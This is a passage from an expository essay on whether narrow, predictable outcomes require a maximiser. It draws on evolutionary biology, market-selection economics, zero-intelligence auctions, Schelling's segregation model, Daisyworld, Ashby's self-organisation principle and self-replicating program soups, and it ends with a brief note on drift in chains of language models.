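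The new strain, when rare, was about twice as fit as its ancestor. Its advantage shrank as it became common but never disappeared, so it could always take over. This is probably because it was good at using what other viruses made the cell produce but poor at making the cell produce those things.

Turner and Chao infected a separate batch of cells with each strain and then mixed the batches, so that the two strains still competed but each virus shared its cell only with its own type. Under these conditions the new strain did worse than the ancestor, which was the last result needed to show a prisoner's dilemma.

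The outcome depends on who meets whom. Suppose a certain fraction of every organism's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random. With the payoffs above, cooperators win from any mixture if this fraction is more than a half, and defectors win if it is less than a third. In between, the two types coexist. In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6*, Turner and Chao later changed the virus's meetings in a similar way, letting the ancestor evolve under strictly clonal conditions to give cooperation a chance. They also caution that nobody knew how general their first result was.

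### One type left by luck

Suppose there are 1,024 organisms, each of a different type, and no type has an advantage. At each step, a random organism copies itself and a random organism dies, so the population stays the same size. Biologists call this *neutral drift*. Types disappear by chance and, without mutation, never come back, so eventually only one is left. This takes about a million births on average, or roughly a thousand lifetimes.

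Every organism in the final population descends from one of the original 1,024. Nothing distinguished those organisms at the start, so each had a 1 in 1,024 chance of being that ancestor. A type with 256 members would have had a 256 in 1,024 chance, or one in four. A neutral type's chance of taking over always equals its share of the population.

Drift reduces our uncertainty about a random member's type from 10 bits to zero, almost the same narrowing as selection produced when one of the 1,024 types had a 10% advantage. But under drift, nobody could have predicted which type would win. Drift therefore scores zero on the measure used by Hledík and colleagues, which compares the outcome with what luck would produce.

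Selection brought the favoured type back after a disaster, but without selection nothing tends to reverse such a loss. Suppose one type has reached half the population when a disaster kills nine-tenths of its members and spares the other types. Its share falls to about 9%, and so does its chance of taking over.

Drift therefore produces concentration without favouring any particular type, and can't by itself refute premise 1. It can also end rock-paper-scissors cycles. Reichenbach and colleagues show that in a finite, well-mixed population, random births and deaths move the types' shares from one loop to another until one type dies out. One of the remaining two then beats the other. The equations predict endless coexistence, but that requires an infinite population.

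### When competition does steer

For competition to lead predictably to a single type, four conditions have to hold, at least roughly:

1. **The advantage must be stable.** A type that multiplies its numbers by 1.5 in good years and 0.6 in bad ones averages 1.05, which seems better than a rival that always just replaces itself. But if good and bad years alternate, its numbers relative to the rival's fall by 10% every two years. An advantage must also be large enough to outweigh luck. In a population of 1,024, an advantage of 0.1% raises a single mutant's chance of taking over only from about 0.1% to about 0.2%.
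2. **There must be enough variation.** Selection can't spread a variant that never arises, and only one of Lenski's twelve populations ever produced bacteria that grew on citrate.
3. **Copying errors must be rare enough.** Otherwise even the fittest type dissolves into its own mutants, as it does beyond Eigen's error threshold.
4. **The advantage must not reverse when the type becomes common.** It may shrink, as it did for Turner and Chao's virus. If it reverses, the population may settle at a mixture, as hawks and doves do, or keep circling.

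None of these conditions requires any participant to compare options, so they don't support premise 1 as a universal claim. They are more useful to a defender who says that only a maximiser can narrow a whole economy or planet. Experimenters can keep a flask warm, stirred and supplied with the same food for years, but nobody keeps conditions constant across a planet, where an advantage in one place or decade may be a handicap in another. The defender would still have to show that the four conditions usually fail on a large scale. The critic can't assume that a process which meets all four will improve anything, because the prisoner's dilemma also meets them.

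## Markets whose traders do not optimise

Economists usually explain markets by assuming that the people in them maximise, with firms choosing whatever brings the highest profit and buyers choosing what they like best among the things they can afford. If markets were predictable only because this assumption is true, economics would support premise 1 at the scale of a whole economy. But critics objected long ago that managers lack both the information and the methods to work out the most profitable course, and some economists replied that the predictions might hold anyway.

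### Survival in place of calculation

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) goes further than the critics by arguing that when the future is uncertain, a manager can't even follow the instruction to maximise profit. Suppose one product will earn about £10,000, and another will either earn £50,000 or lose £20,000. The manager can prefer one gamble to the other, but neither product has the larger profit until the results are in.

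Alchian ignores motives and looks at results. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, not earn the highest possible profit, just as a slow runner can win a race against slower ones.

In his best-known example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller planned for it. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, without any traveller changing course. The location of the petrol therefore steers the traffic, provided that some travellers happened to pick the right road.

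The same reasoning works for wages. Suppose one firm uses four hours of labour and £10 of machinery to make a chair, and another uses two hours and £25. At £5 an hour, the chairs cost £30 and £35, so the firm that uses more labour has the advantage. At £10 an hour, they cost £50 and £45, and the advantage shifts to the firm that uses more machinery. Both employers may truthfully say that higher wages would not change how they make chairs. But if wages rise and the higher-cost firm closes, the trade as a whole will use less labour per chair.

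Firms don't have offspring, so successful practices must spread some other way. Alchian argues that they spread by imitation: managers copy what successful firms have in common, such as a customary mark-up, and some copy it badly and find something better by accident. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that other firms can't learn from a success that nobody achieved on purpose. This is too strong for a mark-up, which anyone can copy without knowing why it works, but it is fair when the cause of the success is hidden.

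Survival can also be pure luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians toss coins in pairs, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if their heirs carried on, a dozen or so would last a thousand years. Anyone who knew where the petrol was could have predicted which road would be busy, but nobody could have predicted which pairs would survive. So a firm's long survival alone is not evidence of foresight.

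### Friedman's stronger claim

Milton Friedman argued more boldly in 1953 that a business prospers when it happens to behave as an informed maximiser would, and otherwise tends to lose resources. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised returns, because natural selection helps to make this true of the firms that survive. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes his argument at length.

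Alchian predicts only that firms whose behaviour is closer to what is currently profitable will grow at the expense of the others. In a footnote, he says economists need not even assume that firms act as if they had done the calculations. Friedman, by contrast, predicts where the process ends. The village bakers, who only had to cover their rent, fit Alchian's account better than Friedman's.

Stephen Enke tried to close this gap in 1951 by arguing that, where competition is active, only firms that come close to optimising can earn enough to survive. Whether he was right depends on the details. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Richard Nelson and Winter in which prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their profits. In this model, the firms that maximise profit grow fastest and take over the market.

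The result can fail once prices respond to what firms do. Which firm is most profitable then depends on how much capital the other firms hold, so an advantage can reverse as the successful firms grow. The process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

When profits depend partly on chance, selection can narrow a population of firms by removing the maximisers. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999) modelled firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, so a run of losses eventually exhausts the reserve and bankrupts it. Firms that keep more money back have some chance of lasting for ever. If new firms are varied enough, then after a long time nearly all the survivors will be firms that did not maximise profits.

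These results support the economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1957 objection that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should put selection into their models and see what follows.

### Which investors keep their money

Applied to investors, Friedman's idea is that those with accurate beliefs should win money from those with inaccurate ones until the accurate investors own nearly everything, and that prices should then reflect the truth. Blume and Easley have worked out when this happens, and a small example based on theirs shows how.

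Suppose it rains on 60% of days, at random. Each day, traders can buy tickets that pay £1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay £1 if it doesn't. Mira puts 60% of her stake on rain and Tom puts 50%, and both reinvest the same share of their wealth. A wet day multiplies Mira's wealth relative to Tom's by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Over ten days with the usual six wet ones, it grows by a factor of

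1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22

If they start with equal wealth, Mira has about 88% of the money after 100 such days. The price of a rain ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it rises from 55p to about 59p. Giving most of Mira's money to Tom would delay the result but not change it.

The price moves exactly as a person's opinion would if she began undecided between the two forecasts and followed Bayes' rule. Blume and Easley conclude that the market is a Bayesian learner, although Mira and Tom never learn anything. The traders in Blume and Easley's model maximise their expected satisfaction, but the arithmetic depends only on how they divide and reinvest their money. Two programs that did this by fixed rules would produce the same prices, so the narrowing here comes from selection.

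The price can't become more accurate than the best trader's estimate. If Tom's only rival puts 80% on rain, Tom is closer to the truth and ends up with nearly all the money, so rain tickets settle at 50p.

A trader with perfect beliefs can also lose by saving too little. Suppose Mira reinvests 95% of her wealth each day and Tom reinvests 98%. Her better forecasts raise her wealth relative to his by about 2% a day, but her spending lowers it by about 3%, so Tom wins. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a *survival index*:

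index = ln β − Σ ρ ln(ρ/ρᵢ)

Here β measures the trader's patience, which in this example equals the share of wealth she reinvests. The sum runs over all possible events, where ρ is the true probability of an event and ρᵢ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Mira's index is about −0.051 and Tom's is about −0.040. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything.

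This index works in *complete markets*, where people can trade on every possible event. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in such markets only patience and beliefs determine who survives, not attitudes to risk. The result can fail in incomplete markets. Suppose some traders are far too optimistic about an asset and push up its price. A trader with accurate beliefs may then decide that saving is not worthwhile and spend more now. This is the best choice by her own objective, but her wealth shrinks and the optimists take over the market. Real markets are surely incomplete, since nobody can trade on every event that might matter to them, so we can't assume that rich traders are the ones with accurate beliefs.

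### Buyers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that the familiar tendency of people to buy less of something when its price rises can arise without maximisers or selection. The textbook explanation is that each buyer reconsiders what is best for her at the new price.

Suppose a buyer with an income of £100 chooses at random from her *budget line*, which is all the combinations of bread and other goods that cost exactly £100. At £2 a loaf, she could buy anywhere from 0 to 50 loaves, so she buys 25 on average. At £4 she could buy at most 25, so the average falls to 12.5. In general, the average is her income divided by twice the price.

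No one can predict what a single buyer will do, but a thousand independent buyers will average between 24 and 26 loaves each at £2 about 97 times in 100. A maximiser who preferred to spend half her income on bread at any price would also buy 25 loaves at £2 and 12.5 at £4. Someone who saw only total sales could therefore easily mistake a town of random buyers for a town of maximisers.

Demand also falls if the buyers stick to their habits. Suppose their purchases are evenly spread between 0 and 50 loaves, and the price doubles. Those who bought up to 25 loaves can carry on as before, but the others can no longer afford their usual amount and cut back to 25. The average purchase falls from 25 loaves to 18.75.

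Only the budget narrows the outcome in these examples. Nobody leaves the market, so there is no selection. The budget narrows only the average purchase, and individual purchases are still scattered over everything a buyer can afford. There is no narrowing if the budget doesn't restrict anyone. If all the buyers chose at random between 0 and 20 loaves and kept the rest of their money, doubling the price to £4 would not change the average purchase, since they could still afford 20 loaves at a total of £80.

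### Random bids in an auction

In a *double auction*, buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices, and a sale takes place when a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. Vernon Smith found in 1962 that human traders in such auctions quickly reach the *equilibrium price*, at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell, even though no trader knows what the goods are worth to the others. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with programs that made random bids and asking prices.

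Gode and Sunder's markets had six buyers and six sellers, who traded one unit at a time. Each buyer had a value, the amount the unit was worth to her, and each seller had a cost. Some trading programs could bid or ask any price. Others faced what Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, so buyers never bid above their value and sellers never asked less than their cost. The *efficiency* of a market is the total gain from its trades as a percentage of the largest gain possible. With the constraint, efficiency was close to 100%, about the same as with human traders. Without it, the programs did not reach an efficient outcome.

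A smaller market shows why. Suppose three buyers value a copy of a book at £10, £9 and £1, and three sellers have costs of £2, £3 and £12. With the constraint, the £1 buyer can never meet a seller's price and the £12 seller can never find a buyer. The other four eventually trade, and their total gain is £14, the maximum possible, whoever trades with whom. Without the constraint, all six will trade if the auction goes on long enough, and the total gain is only £3, or 21% of the maximum.

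If the last buyer's value is £4 instead of £1, she may get one of the cheap copies, which would reduce the total gain to £8 or £9. But buyers who value a copy more are more likely to get one. When a seller asks £3, a buyer who bids at random up to £10 meets the price seven times in ten, while one who bids at random up to £4 meets it one time in four.

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices converge towards equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. In the typical trading periods they compared, prices had a standard deviation of 8.53 among constrained random programs but only 1.70 among people. The programs' prices tend to settle within a period, but they scatter again at the start of the next one because the programs do not learn.

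Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, show that even the average price can differ greatly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that one can predict the difference from the probabilities. For example, suppose twenty sellers each have a cost of £2 and ten buyers each have a value of £10. The equilibrium price is £2, because sellers who would otherwise sell nothing will undercut anyone who charges more. Sellers who choose their prices at random don't undercut each other. If they ask anything from £2 to £10, and one random bid meets one random asking price at a time, the average sale is at £6, however many spare sellers there are. All ten buyers still buy, so the auction is fully efficient even though the price is far above equilibrium.

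Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts that only some market outcomes depend on the traders' intelligence. In these auctions, stable prices depend on it much more than efficiency does. A defender of premise 1 could use this difference. Gjerstad and Shachat report a standard deviation of 1.74, close to the human figure, for maximising programs, which learned from past bids and chose the price with the highest expected gain. But the comparison doesn't include programs that learn by a cruder rule, so it doesn't show that stable prices require maximisers.

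### The constraint and the rules

Gjerstad and Shachat also object to the name "budget constraint". A budget stops a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but if she has £12, it lets her pay £12 for something she values at £10. An auctioneer could prevent this only by finding out how much she valued the item and taking away the extra £2. The constraint is therefore the traders' own refusal to trade at a loss. Leonid Hurwicz, Radner and Stanley Reiter had proved in 1975 that random offers from traders like these lead to efficient results in a broad class of trading processes.

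This is a good criticism of Gode and Sunder, who said that their traders did not seek profits, but it does less to support premise 1. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* finds more rationality in these programs than people had believed, because their trades improve their position, but agrees that they do not maximise. A vending machine also never sells below a set price, and it does this without comparing options.

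Efficiency also depends on the rules of the auction. In Gode and Sunder's version, every sale cancelled all other bids and asking prices, so the remaining traders had to make new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this rule and finds that refusing to trade at a loss is then no longer enough for efficiency. If offers stay in place, a buyer who values a book at £10 but happens to bid £1 may not get it. Learning improved efficiency sharply in auctions without the cancelling rule but reduced it slightly in those with it.

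*Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that prices were less stable and efficiency was lower when smart traders could make any offers they liked, and suggests restricting them. Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, extended the original result to traders who exchange two goods, and attributed it to the structure of the market. That seems right only if the structure includes the constraint on the traders. Removing either the constraint or the cancelling rule can spoil the result, so the two must narrow the outcome together.

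### Whether the designer is the maximiser

People write the rules of an auction, usually because they want it to work well. A defender of premise 1 can therefore say that the designer is a maximiser and the random traders are merely parts of her design. Some economists do act as maximisers in this way. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* recommends using random traders to compare sets of market rules in simulation and select the more promising ones.

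The auction's designer doesn't know who will come or what they will want, so she can't have chosen who gets which book. But she did aim at an efficient result whoever came, as the maker of a thermostat aims at a steady temperature without knowing the weather. If setting the rules in advance counts as driving the outcome, the defender is right about designed auctions, and such auctions are poor evidence against premise 1.

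Becker's buyers and Alchian's travellers are better evidence, because nobody had to design the limits they face. A buyer with £100 can afford fewer loaves at £4 than at £2, and a car stops when it runs out of petrol. Markets do depend on laws about property and debt, but a legislator can protect property without aiming to reduce the hours of labour needed to make a chair.

Counting the designer also creates a problem for the defender. If a person who writes the rules and then takes no further part has driven the outcome, then so could the simulated general whose plan a real ministry carries out, and premise 2 rules that out.

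## Interaction without competition

Becker's random buyers don't affect one another, so only their budgets narrow what they buy. When participants interact, the rules they follow can also narrow the outcome, even if nobody goes bankrupt, dies or has offspring.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a model of this kind in 1969 to explain why cities separate into districts. Its residents belong to two groups, and each wants at least a certain share of their neighbours to come from their own group. A resident with too many neighbours from the other group moves elsewhere (*On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, 2013).

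Suppose six X families and six O families live alternately in twelve houses arranged in a circle. Each family looks at the two nearest houses on each side and wants at least 30% of these four neighbours to be like itself, so it needs at least two. At first, every family has exactly two. Then two next-door neighbours swap houses for some unrelated reason. After that, whenever there is a discontented family of each type, one X and one O swap houses.

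| Step | The street (the last house is next to the first) | Discontented families |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | X O X O X O X O X O X O | 0 |
| Houses 1 and 2 swap | O X X O X O X O X O X O | 4 |
| Houses 4 and 11 swap | O X X X X O X O X O O O | 2 |
| Houses 6 and 9 swap | O X X X X X X O O O O O | 0 |

The two groups are now completely separate. The average family has gone from 50% similar neighbours to 75%, though every family was content with 50%. Four pairs could have swapped at the third line of the table. One of those swaps would have restored the alternating street, and the other three lead to complete separation.

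The result overshoots what anyone asked for because discontented O's leave places where X's are already concentrated. In a full city on a grid, everyone has eight neighbours and again wants 30% of them to be of their own kind, which now means three. A discontented X has at most two X neighbours. A discontented O also has at most two neighbours of its own kind, so at least six of its neighbours are X's. When they swap, the X moves to a place with at least five X neighbours, though three would have been enough.

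Each swap also increases the number of neighbouring pairs of the same type by at least six, even though nobody in the city counts these pairs. The number can't rise for ever, so the swapping must stop.

In Schelling's own version, people move into empty houses. *Dynamic models of residential segregation* (2009) explains that one later analyst let residents swap homes instead because his mathematics couldn't deal with vacancies. Both versions produce segregation. *Emergence* (2025) reports that a preference of 30% is enough to produce it when people move into empty houses, and that much stronger preferences open up a strip of empty land between the groups. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) proves that tolerant residents on a grid become highly segregated under the conditions it studies.

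The model tends to separate the groups, with each gathering in one area, but that area can differ from run to run. On the circular street, the X families could have ended up in any six adjacent houses.

An integrated city is likely to become segregated even if everyone prefers integration, according to Singh, Vainchtein and Weiss's *Limit Sets for Natural Extensions of Schelling's Segregation Model* (2010). The sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare argued that segregation requires people to react at a sharp threshold, and that a city tends to integrate if they respond to small changes. *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (2008) argues in reply that when preferences are strong relative to chance, responding to small changes can make people more segregated, even if they all prefer diversity. So segregation doesn't depend on thresholds, but the details of how people respond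 still affect the outcome.

*Dynamic models of residential segregation* points out that the model leaves out income, institutions and the social structure of cities. The model shows that mild preferences could separate a city, but not that they did. According to *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (2015), only one earlier experiment, a small one using the one-dimensional version, had tested the model's predictions on people.

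Schelling's residents resemble the satisficing baker. They check whether the share of neighbours like themselves meets a threshold and don't look for the best house, so they aren't maximisers in the strict sense. Even if they had finer preferences and chose the best house available, each would only be choosing a house, and none would be aiming to separate the city.

Changing the interaction rule can also lead to concentrated wealth instead of equal wealth. In *The biased interaction game*, Mercy and Neil (2025) simulated fifty agents who met in random pairs, pooled some of their wealth and divided it again. When every agent had to play a passive strategy, which favours the poorer agent in each pair, all fifty ended up equally rich regardless of their starting wealth. Two agents ended up with nearly everything when all had to play an active strategy, and which two depended on starting wealth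 and on luck in the early meetings.

### Daisyworld

Schelling's residents eventually stay put, but in Daisyworld, a model planet that James Lovelock invented, the interaction keeps correcting the temperature while something outside keeps pushing it up. Lovelock had suggested, in an idea he called Gaia, that life helps to keep the Earth habitable. Critics, including the biologist Richard Dawkins, replied that this would require organisms to plan ahead. The model was Lovelock's answer, as Wood, Ackland and colleagues recount in *Daisyworld* (2008).

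The planet has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, and its sun slowly brightens. Only black and white daisies grow there. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%, so a patch of black daisies is warmer than bare ground and a patch of white ones is cooler. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, gave both types the same growth rate at a local temperature of T degrees Celsius:

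growth rate = 1 − ((T − 22.5) ÷ 17.5)²

This is highest at 22.5 °C and falls to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C. New daisies can grow only on bare ground, and 30% of all daisies die in each unit of time. An area of daisies therefore stays constant when

growth rate × share of bare ground = 0.3

If both types persist, this must hold for both of them. They share the same bare ground, so their growth rates must be equal. Black daisies are always warmer than white ones, and two different temperatures give the same growth rate only if one is as far above 22.5 °C as the other is below it. With Watson and Lovelock's figures, the two differ by 10 °C, so the black daisies settle at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C. The growth rate is then about 0.92 for both, and daisies cover about 67% of the planet.

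The sun's brightness doesn't appear in this calculation. A brighter sun changes only the mixture of daisies. At first it warms both types, which moves the black daisies further from 22.5 °C and the white ones closer to it, so white daisies spread and black ones decline. The planet then reflects more light, and the local temperatures return to 27.5 °C and 17.5 °C. Watson and Lovelock stress that nothing in the system holds a reference temperature, unlike a thermostat with a dial.

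The planet's average temperature falls slightly as the sun brightens, because the cooler daisies cover more and more of the surface. According to Wood and colleagues, both types coexist when the sun's brightness is between about 0.75 and 1.38 times its standard value. Over that range the average falls from roughly 26 °C to roughly 20 °C, while a planet without life would warm by about 46 °C.

Lenton and Lovelock (2001), in *Daisyworld revisited*, follow the planet's whole history. Black daisies can first grow when the sun's brightness reaches about 0.68, and their spread warms the planet quickly. White daisies join them and gradually replace them. Once only white daisies are left, the planet can't reflect any more light, so it begins to warm, and at about 1.5 the daisies die out and the temperature jumps. Until then the planet has stayed within a range of 11 °C, though the sun has brightened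 enough to warm a dead planet by 60 °C. Daisies of the same colour as the ground, which can't affect the temperature, survive only between 0.74 and 1.11.

The collapse is hard to undo. If the sun dims again, white daisies can't return until its brightness has fallen to about 1.16. At a brightness of 1.3, living daisies keep the planet at about 20 °C, but without them it would be close to 50 °C. A single white daisy would cool its own patch by only about 5 °C, too little for it to grow. The living planet and the dead one each have a basin of attraction, and the living planet's basin shrinks as the sun brightens. Lenton and Lovelock tested this by suddenly killing half of the daisies. The daisies recovered at most levels of brightness, but at about 1.35 the loss ended all life on the planet.

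### Whether Daisyworld is built to regulate

The model may regulate temperature because its inventors made sure that it would. Weber and Robinson argue in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system* that its equations largely disconnect the equilibrium temperature from the incoming sunlight, so the temperature will obviously be stable. They single out the formula for how heat moves between patches, and Wood and colleagues agree that it matters. If heat spreads perfectly, or not at all, the two types can no longer regulate the temperature together.

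Wood and colleagues also call the original model a special case. A black daisy warms both itself and the planet, so what helps a daisy locally also pushes the planet's temperature in the direction that daisies need. The local and global effects of real organisms seldom align in this way.

Watson and Lovelock had anticipated part of this objection and reversed one of the effects. They supposed that white clouds form over the warm black daisies, so black daisies cool the planet. White daisies then lose their advantage and die out, but the black ones still hold the temperature fairly steady, on the cold side of 22.5 °C. This works because the growth rate has a peak. Whichever way daisies push the temperature, they eventually reach a region where more daisies would mean slower growth, and the process balances there.

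Dawkins raised a different problem: some daisies might save resources by not making pigment and still enjoy the climate that others maintain. Lovelock added grey daisies that did this and grew faster, and they made little difference, because they do well only when the temperature is already good. In Lenton and Lovelock's version with such cheats, life lasted over exactly the same range of solar brightness as it did without them.

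Daisies that adapt to the climate are a more serious threat. Wood and colleagues describe a model in which a plant called kudzu is as dark as the black daisies but grows best at 33 °C. It displaces the black daisies and heats the planet until the white daisies die, followed by everything else. In another model, by Robertson and Robinson, the daisies' preferred temperature drifts towards the current temperature, and regulation weakens even if the drift is slow. Lenton and Lovelock reply that unlimited adaptation is absurd, since it lets life flourish near absolute zero. When they limited how far daisies could adapt, life survived at brightnesses from 0.51 to 2.32.

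Dyke (2009), in *The Daisyworld control system*, goes further and concludes that regulation emerges because of Darwinian evolution, not in spite of it. That seems too general, because in one model that Wood and colleagues review, both colour and preferred temperature can evolve, and the climate swings for hundreds of generations at a time as cheats spread, cause a collapse and die back. Life survives, but the outcome is much less narrow.

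Daisyworld is therefore weak evidence about the Earth, which Watson and Lovelock said plainly they weren't trying to model. It is stronger evidence against premise 1, because choosing convenient daisies doesn't make any of them a maximiser. A defender of the premise can still treat the modeller as the maximiser, as with the designer of an auction, but the cloud test makes this less convincing, since the planet kept regulating its temperature after its designers reversed one of the effects they had built in.

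Daisyworld is a mixed case, however, because the daisies compete for bare ground. In the original model, this competition keeps their total area constant while the mixture changes. A simplified version by Inman Harvey, which Wood and colleagues describe, removes the competition. Each type has its own bed, and its population depends only on the temperature there. The beds exchange heat but not ground, so neither type can take the other's place. The planet still regulates its temperature. The main difference is that its average temperature now rises slightly as the sun brightens, whereas in the original it falls. Competition therefore affects the details of regulation, but the exchange of heat and the peak in the growth rate are enough to produce it.

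### Ashby's principle

Streets and planets can settle into narrow outcomes easily, so perhaps everything does. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of self-organising systems, came close to this view in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), where he claimed that any isolated system that follows fixed laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces Ashby's argument. Systems in general go to equilibrium, and most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system that reaches equilibrium has gone from a larger number of states to a smaller one. Ashby calls this selection in a "purely objective sense", because the system leaves some states and stays in others.

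Things stop changing, by definition, when they reach a state in which they don't change, but it is not true by definition that there are few such states. If a system has a million states and we pick at random the one that follows each, on average only about 1,250 of them lie on loops (counting a state that leads to itself as a loop of one). Every path ends in one of these loops, so the system narrows by about 9.6 bits, though nobody designed it to.

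This works only because several states can share a successor. The reversible laws that physicists usually apply to isolated systems don't allow that, so under those laws Ashby's systems can narrow only in coarse variables. Some systems with irreversible rules also never come to rest. They enter a loop instead, which may be long, as when rock, paper and scissors keep replacing one another. Ashby's principle therefore describes well what to expect from irreversible systems, but it isn't a law for all isolated ones.

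The part about adapted organisms adds less than it seems to, because if "adapted" means only that something persists in its surroundings, a boulder at the foot of a hill is adapted too. We also can't use the principle to predict which states will persist. For Daisyworld we had to work out the 17.5 °C and 27.5 °C from the growth rate, and Ashby's argument would have been equally true of a planet where everything died. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an annotated reading list, calls it remarkable that his paper on self-organising systems in effect denies that such systems exist. For Ashby, a system's organisation is the rule that takes it from one state to the next. If that rule seems to change with the state, it is really part of a larger rule that stays the same.

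In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) gives three conditions under which a single thing, with no population and no offspring, can become intricate through random changes. Its features must vary at random, some states must last longer than others, and a new state must last about as long as the recent ones did. The third condition, which he calls memory, allows gains to build up.

His example is a lock with 23 letter wheels and a 23-letter target phrase. If all the wheels spin at random once a second, the expected wait for the phrase is about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the expected wait is at most about ten minutes, even if the letters have to come right one at a time and in order. This takes only one lock, which makes no copies of itself. A stack of sieves that sorts gravel also leaves a narrow result, with only the smallest stones at the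 bottom, but it can't produce anything that wasn't in the gravel. Ashby's principle covers both the lock and the sieves, though only a process like the lock's could explain something as unlikely as an eye.

Arthur applies his conditions to Gaia, using Daisyworld as an example, in reply to the objection that a planet can't evolve because there is only one of it and it has no daughters. Somebody did choose the lock's target phrase, but Arthur answers that the phrase stands for whatever state happens to last longest, and that in nature the surroundings determine which state that is.

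### Programs that copy themselves

In some systems, interaction comes first and competition appears later. Around 1990, Walter Fontana let small computer functions act on one another at random and kept their total number fixed. Often the whole collection turned into copies of the simplest function, which returns whatever it receives. When this function acts on a copy of itself, it therefore produces another copy.

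In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) looked for something less trivial. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, which can move a position along the program, change a byte, copy a byte or repeat a step. In each round, or *epoch*, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result for a limited time and separates the halves again. Programs can overwrite themselves and their partners while they run. Nothing scores the programs, and the computer never adds or removes one.

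A program that copies itself over its partner needs little more than a loop that copies one byte across and moves to the next. When such a program spreads, the soup becomes repetitive, and a standard text compressor can suddenly shrink it much further. The researchers used this change to detect takeovers, which happened within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

They then tested where the self-copiers came from:

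- In the standard runs, the computer also changed a few bytes at random. Without these mutations, takeovers were about as frequent.
- With no mutations and a fixed sequence of pairings, about half of the runs ended in a takeover.
- In runs of only 128 epochs, three in 1,000 did. Chance alone therefore rarely put a successful self-copier into the soup at the start.
- When the researchers added one self-copier that they had written by hand, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. A new self-copier is thus more likely to vanish than to spread quickly, often because its partner overwrites it.

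Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. In a version of Forth, another language they tested, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier they could write in SUBLEQ took up 60 bytes, but a variant that needed only 25 produced none either. A hand-written copier quickly took over in both, so the narrow outcome was stable there even though the programs' interactions didn't produce it.

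A follow-up from the same group casts doubt on part of the conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a direct test for self-copying, which runs a program with a series of random partners and checks how much of the program survives. This let them record when the first self-copier appeared, whether or not it later took over.

| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier, on average |
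|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Interaction was about six times faster than blind guessing, but guessing from the last mixture was about 53 times faster than interaction. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in this soup is not an unusually powerful way to search. That is fair, although the best mixtures contain some of the experimenters' knowledge of what a self-copier needs. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza similarly found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search.

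Random guessing never narrows the soup, however, because programs that don't interact can't spread. Knierim and colleagues also blocked interactions that joined too many separately copied pieces. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. So chance can produce the first self-copier, but the soup narrows only if programs interact.

The takeover itself is selection, since each copy replaces another program. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that their programs compete implicitly for space, although nobody programmed them to. This makes the soup a mixed case like Daisyworld, except that the competitors in the soup weren't present at the start. None of the programs compares options. The soup tends to fill up with self-copiers, at least in languages where short ones exist, but different runs fill up with different ones.

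### Conversations between language models

Language models are more complicated participants, but they can also drift towards common forms when they exchange text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez and colleagues passed a text along a chain of models, each working from the previous one's version, and tracked properties such as length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity. Small changes accumulated, and the texts moved more strongly towards typical values of these properties under open-ended instructions than under strict ones.

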